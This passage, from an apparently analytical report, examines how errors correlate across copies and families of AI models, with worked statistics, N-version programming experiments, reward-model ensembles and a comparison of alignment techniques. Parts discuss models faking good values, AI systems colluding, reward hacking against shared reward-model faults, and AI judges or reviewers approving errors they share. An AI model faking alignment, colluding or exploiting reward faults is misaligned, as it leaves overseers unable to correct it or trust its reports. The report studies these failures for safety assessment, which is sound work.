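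A lower error rate for each user does not guarantee a better total outcome, even without any unexpected shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice. A separate ranking, even a slightly less accurate one, would add new information. The harms do not simply add up, because one firm's choice changes which candidates are left for the other.

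*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on this loss. In a more general version of the model, where each firm picks the source of advice that suits it best, the hired candidates are together worth at least half as much, on average, as under the best possible assignment of sources. The proof requires that each source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than to reverse them. The guaranteed share shrinks as sources depart from this condition, and there is no guarantee if they can violate it without limit. Value errors can violate it, because a model that has learned to value the wrong quality may repeatedly rank the worse candidate first. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of error this report examines.

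In a simulated financial market, the average error fell under some conditions and rose under others. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, using one family of models in each run. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the signal of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and true value became five to seven times as large as with random traders. Only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

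The long-run average therefore depends on how often the agents are misled. Even agents that made no errors in ordinary times would do worse than random traders if they were misled more than about a fifth of the time, or a seventh at the upper end of the measured range. These errors concern facts rather than values. The results also don't isolate the effect of sharing a model, because every agent read the same comments. Ross and colleagues expect that mixing model families would not remove this shared influence.

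Sharing a model also changes how long a flaw lasts. One repair reaches every copy, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* adds that discrimination may be easier to find when outcomes can be traced to a single ranking. But a shared flaw can also go unnoticed for longer, because there is no differently trained model to compare with. For example, comparing models in a mixed population might expose a flaw within a year, after ten errors. A shared flaw might cause one error if the developer spots it at once, or 100 if it goes unnoticed for ten years. The shared model then does more harm on average if the chance of the flaw going unnoticed for ten years is above about 9%.

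*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes one way a mistake can last. People choose repeatedly between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone who sees that record abandons it, and no new evidence corrects the mistake. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices, people using a single shared record failed to identify the better option more often than groups with separate records, and a proof extends the result to any sufficiently long series. Deliberate experiments, which most large online platforms run, reduce the problem. Experiments may help less with value errors, because a system that tries the neglected option will judge the result by the same mistaken values.

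### When errors do more damage in bad years

The remaining condition can fail even if no error makes another one worse. In the example of the system that closes tenants' repair requests too early, suppose that nine winters in ten are mild and one is harsh. Each instance has a 0.5% chance of wrongly closing a heating request in a mild winter and a 5.5% chance in a harsh one, which averages 1%. Each error does 0.9 units of harm in a mild winter and 1.9 in a harsh one, which averages 1 unit across winters. Multiplying these averages for 1,000 instances gives 10 units, as before. But a mild winter brings five errors and 4.5 units of harm, while a harsh one brings 55 errors and 104.5 units, so the true average is 14.5 units.

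The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the covariance is positive because cold weather raises both the number of errors and the damage each one does. This effect is separate from error correlation between instances. If every error did one unit of damage whatever the weather, the instances would still tend to err in the same winters, with a correlation of about 0.02, but the average harm would stay at 10 units. The link between probability and severity raises expected harm even for a single instance working alone, from 0.01 to 0.0145 units a year.

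Risk managers in finance call this wrong-way risk, and it appears in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of AI agents that handle customer requests. Nagaraj and Lee describe the harm in a session as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and its reach (how many accounts, records or dollars it can affect). An attack worsens all three factors at once by making harmful actions more likely, cutting the share of the damage that can be recovered from 85% to 25%, and multiplying the reach by 2.5.

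Multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session. Across 500,000 simulated sessions, the true average was $1,775, or 2.12 times as much. (The $59 per agent in the fleet calculation counted only recoverable losses.) The understatement is worse in the tail. Sessions with attacks made up about 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%, and the 99.9th percentile loss was about $373,000, 210 times the true average. The factor of 2.12 depends on illustrative parameters and on attacks rather than value errors, but multiplying averages will understate the expected loss wherever the conditions that make errors likely also make them costly.

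An assessor can avoid it by averaging the harm over errors instead of over conditions. In the heating example, more than half of all errors happen in harsh winters, so the average error does 1.45 units of harm, and ten errors give the correct total of 14.5. This works only if the records include a harsh winter. Five years of records have a 59% chance of containing none, in which case the assessor would estimate an expected harm of only 4.5 units a year.

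## Measuring how far the errors are shared

Even a correlation r of 0.01 matters in a large population, so the assessor needs to estimate r precisely. The assessor has to put many instances through the same situations and count how often they go wrong together, because a model's accuracy score does not show how correlated the errors are.

### Running the test

The assessor first chooses situations that resemble the system's real work. For the landlord's system, these could be 500 past repair requests, some from harsh winters. Before looking at any output, the assessor defines an error, such as closing a request when the tenant last wrote that the fault was still there. The assessor then runs 30 fresh instances on each request. Suppose 150 of the 15,000 runs, or 1%, wrongly close a request.

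The correlation depends on where those 150 errors fall. Thirty runs of one request make 435 pairs, so the whole test has 217,500 pairs. If every run goes wrong on five requests and none on the others, both instances err in 2,175 pairs, or 1%. If the errors are spread over 50 requests, with three on each, both err in only 150 pairs, or 0.069%. The correlation compares this share with the share expected under independence:

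r = (share of pairs in which both err − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

This gives 1 when the errors fall on five requests and about 0.06 when they fall on fifty.

Counting pairs of runs gives a better estimate of r than squaring each request's observed error rate, because squaring in effect also pairs every run with itself. With 30 runs per request, squaring gives an r of about 0.03 even when the errors are independent. For 1,000 instances, that would inflate the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 18.

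It is worth running each request many times because double errors are rare. At p = 1%, two independent instances both err in 0.01% of pairs, and two instances with a correlation of r = 0.01 both err in about 0.02%. Suppose the assessor can make 150,000 runs. Testing 75,000 requests twice each would produce seven or eight double errors under independence and about 15 at r = 0.01, a difference that chance could easily hide. Testing 5,000 requests 30 times each would produce about 220 under independence and 430 at r = 0.01. The pairs from one request are not independent evidence, but the difference is still much clearer.

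This r applies to instances that receive the same request, but in deployment most instances handle different ones. If two instances receive the same request with probability c and unrelated requests otherwise, the correlation between their errors is c times r. For an error that every instance makes on the same request, r is 1, so the correlation is only 0.01 if two instances have a 1 in 100 chance of receiving that request together.

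Finally, the assessor repeats the test under stress by giving every instance the same alarming news, hostile instruction or faulty update. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, the stress was a set of misleading comments that every agent read. Suppose that instances err independently at a rate of 0.5% in ordinary conditions and 50.5% under a stress that affects all of them 1% of the time. The average error rate is still 1%. Neither test alone would show a correlation, because the errors are independent within each condition. But the error rate varies between conditions, so the formula for a hidden error rate gives an r of 0.25. The assessor therefore has to combine the two results, weighting each by how often its condition occurs.

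### Bias and variance in copies of one model

The error across copies of one model consists of bias, which recurs in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers. If an error scores 1 and a correct action 0, and each copy errs on a request with probability q, the average squared error is q. It splits into q² of squared bias and q(1 − q) of variance. The squared error is therefore all bias when every copy gets the request wrong, but 10% squared bias and 90% variance when a tenth of them do.

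Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". With errors scored as 0 or 1, error-incoherence (I) converts directly into error correlation. One minus I is the chance that a second copy errs on a request that another copy has got wrong, so

r = (1 − I − p) / (1 − p)

At an error rate of 1%, an error-incoherence of 90% gives an r of about 0.09, and even 98% gives about 0.01. So even when errors are overwhelmingly inconsistent, their correlation can account for most of the spread in a large population whose members face the same situation.

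The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training goals. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs per set. A check with 100 runs per question showed that 30 were enough for a stable average across questions, though not for every individual question.

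Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues also found this pattern within single questions. When they split each question's runs at the median length, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but clearly less consistent in its errors. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy.

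Another experiment shows why bias matters more than variance in a large population. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the group's size, but bias stayed the same.

We can learn little about value errors from these results, because most of the tasks had a correct answer and the researchers saw no meaningful flaw in the goals the models had learned from. The researchers divide bias into two kinds, a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. If developers specify the objective badly, the researchers expect the second kind to dominate, because greater capability reduces variance and the first kind. An error of the second kind would appear in every copy. The questions about attitudes come closest to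 values. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one of them, about being disconnected, on almost every run, but the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable in the set.

The study also concluded that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the bias is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million would count as highly incoherent but might still pursue harmful goals competently. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent in their errors as smaller ones. In the open Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

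Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's co-authors, replied that a model with so little bias would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between instances, unless training had instilled that goal directly. A shared value error falls under that exception. In another reply, the research team conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency". The team's revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

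The better-supported finding, about long reasoning, also has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions, regardless of which model answers them. An assessor needs to know how often copies repeat an error and can measure that without knowing the cause, so this dispute hardly matters to them. RobertM's objection does matter, and the formula for r supports it, because r depends on the error rate as well as on variance's share.

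### Errors shared by different models

The same test works for models with different weights. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, defines error correlation as the ordinary statistical correlation between two models' errors on the same new input, so it is on the same scale as r. Li, Sarna and Lin fine-tuned eight language models on one collection of financial news and found that the models' errors were more widely correlated than those of image classifiers trained on a common set of pictures.

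Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, of more than 350 language models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

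Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the 71-model leaderboard, agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 2 points higher when both came from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points and a shared base architecture added nearly 8. Buying from several leading developers may therefore provide less diversity than a buyer would expect from the number of suppliers.

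The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not belong in the variance formula because the error correlation, r, depends on how often both are wrong. If two models each err independently on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 4% of them, and their error correlation is zero even if they always choose the same wrong answer in those cases. In the running example, any error causes one unit of harm, so only r matters. Choosing the same wrong action matters when errors in one direction add up and errors in opposite directions cancel.

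Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

Comparing models of different accuracy requires a correction, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA:

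CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two such models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if their top answers differ. For equally accurate models that give a single answer to two-option questions, CAPA equals r.

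Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Like Kim and colleagues, they tested the models on questions with known answers, not on values.

Hard questions could produce such a trend without any shared training. Suppose no model misses the easy half of a test, and on the hard half each model errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. The average error rate is 10%, so if errors were independent across the whole test, two models would both err on 1% of questions. They would actually both err on 2%, which gives an r of 0.11. Accurate models miss mainly hard questions, where they may all give the same wrong answer. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more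 similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of their trend.

Mistakes in the answer key also look like shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. In such cases, the models agreed because the test was flawed. The problem grows as models become more accurate. If 1% of the key is wrong and a model answers those questions correctly, they make up a tenth of its recorded errors when the model scores 90%, and half when it scores 98%.

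In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question, and corrected for the difficulty of each question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, and counted only the agreement above that level.

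Tieman and Markou also tried to predict, without an answer key, which pairs of models would fail together. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. If one model's text takes few extra bytes to store once the compressor has processed the other's, the two texts share patterns. After removing the effect of simple character frequencies, they found that models with less in common failed together less often. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. The relationship was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. An assessor could use the method to choose which models to test first, but it is too weak to replace the test.

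Their baseline also removes any error that all 38 models share, because the error becomes part of the expected agreement. Such an error could do more damage than any other. Subtracting it makes sense when the assessor wants to know whether replacing one model with another would reduce correlation, but an estimate of the worst year should include it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical of human forecasters. But the paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters give independent random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.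 Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore poor evidence of shared flaws. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Shared moral judgments

Value errors are hard to measure because people don't agree on the correct answers. Researchers can use human judgments as a reference, look for model judgments that change when nothing morally relevant has changed, or compare which moral considerations different models emphasise.

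*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with human judges on 500 short moral cases. Three people judged each case, deciding for instance whether an excuse for breaking a duty was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of cases. Pairs of models agreed with each other on 91% of cases on average, compared with 88% for pairs of human judges.

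These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the models' departures from the majority. If the departures were independent, two models would agree on about 80% of cases. Agreement on 91% implies a correlation of about 0.56, far above the 0.1 in the running example's middle case. But a departure from the majority is not necessarily an error. The human agreement rate implies that the judges split two to one on roughly 18% of cases. The models departed from the majority on 11% or 12% of cases, so all their departures could be on cases that also divided the judges. The estimate also applies only when two models face the same case.

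The models' stated reasons were even more alike. When explaining why an everyday action was wrong, people and models chose from ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in choices averaged 0.69 between two of the three leading models, 0.42 between two humans, and 0.35 between a human and a model. The last average also includes four smaller models. Machidon and colleagues do not treat the stated reasons as proof of how the models reach their verdicts. Still, if models from three companies emphasise the same principles, they may also make the same mistakes in unfamiliar cases.

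The lack of agreed right answers matters less when two cases differ only in a detail that should be irrelevant. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote 550 sentences about fairness in 27 versions each, changing only the pronoun, number or gender of the person described, and asked nine models from six families to label every version fair or unfair. The models tended to favour non-binary subjects and disfavour male ones, and the researchers report consistent biases across all six families. If the person's gender has no bearing on the claim, these shifts are mistakes whatever the right label is. This is the most direct evidence here that separately developed models share a value error, although the models had to answer with a single digit, and several were small.

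There is also evidence that models' values differ. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the conduct was in 116 short scenes and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The scenes tested concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, but the weight given to each concern differed between companies. As models became more capable, their ratings moved further from the human average.

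Advanced models can move away from people's values without moving away from each other's, so their errors may not be less correlated. Kirgis found that almost every company's more capable models gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. If that change is a mistake, the companies' models increasingly share it. But average American opinion does not settle what is right, so the change may not be a mistake, in which case it is not evidence of value errors. The differences between companies suggest that using models from several suppliers would provide some diversity of values, but the study does not measure how much.

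Assessors without an answer key may have another AI model judge the results. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models, using questions whose answers the researchers knew but withheld from the judges. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. If the judge shares a value error with the models it assesses, the test will understate the error rate and could miss the most widely shared errors altogether.

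### Why 10,000 copies can count as ten

Correlation also reduces how much a test reveals about the average error rate. By the variance formula, the average of n correlated results varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent results:

Effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If 10,000 copies face one situation and r is 0.1, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 1,000.9, or about ten. With an error rate of 1%, an assessor who treated the copies as independent would report a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The correct figure is about 3.1 points, roughly three times the error rate. At r = 0.01, the effective sample size is about 99. It cannot exceed 1/r, however many copies the assessor adds.

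Testing more situations helps more than testing more copies. If errors are correlated only within a situation, 100 situations with 100 copies each, still 10,000 runs in total, give an effective sample size of about 917 at r = 0.1. But adding situations does not help with a fault that affects all of them at once, such as a flawed update or a misleading news report, unless the test includes that fault.

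A long record of real use has the same limitation. If a shared fault has not occurred in N independent periods, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its chance per period is below about 3/N. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without the fault. Running 1,000 copies for three years does not provide 3,000 independent years, because all the copies run during the same three years.

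Stress tests avoid some of this wait by triggering the fault deliberately. If testers find a message that makes 400 of 1,000 copies err, they learn how large the failure could be. The test provides no evidence of how often such a message would reach every copy, so they still have to estimate that separately.

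## Checking whether backups fail with the system they back up

The running example has so far left out backups. The landlord might have a second model review each closed repair request, keep an older system ready to take over, or send doubtful cases to staff. These backups can prevent most of the harm if they work when the main system fails. But a backup may make the same mistake as the main system, or it may work correctly but lack the capacity to handle a thousand errors at once.

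### What a second channel buys

When several systems can each do the same job, reliability engineers call each system a channel and each occasion when the job is needed a demand. Suppose two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). With a third such channel, all three would fail on one demand in a billion.

The failure probabilities of a system and its backup can't simply be multiplied together if a common cause can make both fail. The nuclear industry led the work on accounting for common causes, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual,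 the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

If β is 10%, the common cause disables both channels on 0.1 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in 10,000. Separate failures coincide on fewer than one demand in a million, so the pair fails together about a hundred times as often as independent channels would. A third or fourth channel hardly helps, because the common cause disables it too. Even a β of 0.1% would double the rate of joint failure that independent channels would have.

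For rare failures, β nearly equals the error correlation r between two channels. The earlier population with one rare shared fault is a beta-factor model with a β of about 10%, since total failures account for 1.01 of its 10 expected errors a year.

A small β is hard to demonstrate by testing. By the 3/N rule for clean records, an operator would need about three million demands without a joint failure to be 95% confident that a pair fails together less than once per million demands. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must fail extremely rarely.

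### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Having separate teams build the channels is one way to seek independence. In N-version programming, N teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. For any input, let θ be the proportion of possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. θ works like the hidden error rate Q, except that it varies from input to input instead of from year to year. If the average failure rate is p, two separately written programs both fail with probability p² + Var(θ). Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard; otherwise, the programs tend to fail on the same harder inputs.

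Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect with a hypothetical population of programs. About 99% of inputs cause no failures, the hardest inputs cause 10% of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program. In the example, it fails only about 100 times less often, although the correlation between any two programs' failures is just 0.03.

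Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that more than half of the programs get wrong. If 60% of them fail on an input, a program picked at random fails 60% of the time, a majority vote of five fails 68% of the time, and a vote of a very large panel almost always fails. This is especially worrying for value errors, because most of the available models may share a mistake that comes from common training.

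Engineers were already relying on separately written programs when researchers tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. That comparison gives no warning if both programs make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All 27 passed 200 random tests before the main trial, where they ran on the same million inputs.

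Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others handled only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these faults. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so separating the teams geographically had not prevented shared faults.

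The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared faults.

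*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems and 23 models generated 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake appeared in all three languages and was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

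Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting bad individual programs. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on 419. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input. But about a third of the groups failed, on an average of roughly 416 inputs each, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

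Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking a model for unconventional solutions hardly changed which tests its programs failed. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Part of that increase may come from the researchers' measure, which rises with the number of tests, because there were about twice as many edge-case tests.

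### When the reviewer shares the value error

These experiments concern programming errors, but a shared value error can also defeat a backup. A reviewing model often has more in common with the system it checks than the students had with each other, since both may run on the same base model or have learned from the same human feedback. If the people who gave that feedback tended to reward closing repair requests, both models may have learned to favor closing them. The reviewer then detects that the flat is still cold, as the first model did, but approves the closure anyway. Kim and colleagues observed a similar pattern with factual errors in AI judges, which marked a wrong answer as correct if they had made the same mistake themselves.

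A reviewer can have a good overall catch rate and still have this weakness. Suppose testers plant 900 slips and 100 value errors among the landlord's requests, and the reviewer catches 90% of the slips but none of the value errors. Its overall catch rate is 81%. An assessor therefore has to measure the catch rate for value errors separately.

The same reviewer would greatly reduce the average harm in the population with one rare shared fault, but would not improve its worst years. If the reviewer catches 90% of the background errors and none of the shared ones, the expected harm falls from 10 units a year to about 1.9, more than half of which comes from total failures. The expected shortfall for the worst 0.1% of years stays at 1,000 units.

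A fallback system can have the same problem. If the landlord replaces a faulty model with the previous version, the older model may contain the same flaw, because developers often build new versions from old ones. A simple rule to leave every request open and phone a duty manager is much less convenient, but it cannot inherit a flaw from the model's training.

Shared tests can also make a system and its reviewer more alike, even if they have different origins. If developers run the same safety tests on both models and fix every error they find, the only errors left in either model are ones the tests miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

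### Do groups of reward models share errors?

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, so that one model's mistaken preference has less influence. Experiments on such groups come close to testing shared value errors directly, because a reward model is a value model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of five. In some groups, all five models started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. In others, each model started from a separately pre-trained network, with different initial weights and a different sample of text.

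The groups of reward models did better than single models, especially when their members were pre-trained separately. In one test, a single model or a group chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with a summary from the original system. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a group whose members shared pre-training, and 90% with a group whose members were pre-trained separately.

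However, Eisenstein and colleagues found five faults that every reward model in a group rewarded. For example, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training against a group, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original text. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of errors.

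Training makes shared errors matter more because it pushes a model towards whatever scores highly. If all five reward models overrate lists, nothing in the combined score discourages lists, and the model produces more and more of them. A group of reward models can therefore look diverse on ordinary answers and still give similar scores to the unusual answers that training produces. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns of the same problem in judges with related data, architectures and preference signals.

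Eisenstein and colleagues used small reward models, with at most 3 billion parameters, but much stronger models also share errors when they judge responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from a collection of safety preferences. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. The judges chose the preferred response 71% of the time on average. A majority vote would have been right about 80% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right only 68% of the time, no better than the average judge. People often disagree about such preferences, so disputed labels may account for some of the correlation.

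Mixing strong and weak judges helped on these pairs. A panel of 11 that combined leading models with small open ones was right 71% of the time, while its members averaged 67%. On an easier set of 400 pairs, the three leading models alone did slightly better than the mixed panel, at 93% compared with 92%. Larger panels can also be unanimously wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested judges on a labelling task, not on values, and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

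### Seven alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

Developers also combine different training techniques so that if one protection fails, another should hold, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Under the beta-factor model with β at 10%, meaning that 10% of each protection's failures are shared by all ten, they would all fail together 1% of the time.

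Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), another AI that follows written principles (RLAIF), or a less capable supervisor (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one. Representation engineering changes a network's internal activity directly. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.

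They then considered seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good values | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
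| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad conduct causes bad conduct elsewhere | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

They left three cases open: whether debate would cost too much, and whether Scientist AI would withstand extreme abilities or collusion.

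The three feedback techniques take few resources to use, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining these two, although it is still uncertain whether debate works in practice.

This comparison is about values, because the techniques are meant to give models the right ones. But Dung and Mai reached their conclusions by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They did not cover monitoring or safety evaluations, which could catch errors that remain after training. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they list in their table as free of problems with deception and collusion but describe in the text as possibly prone to both.

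Counting shared weaknesses also does not measure correlation, because two techniques might share five weaknesses that rarely matter while another two share one that matters often. Estimating β would require the probability of each condition and the chance that each technique fails under that condition.

### When too many errors arrive at once

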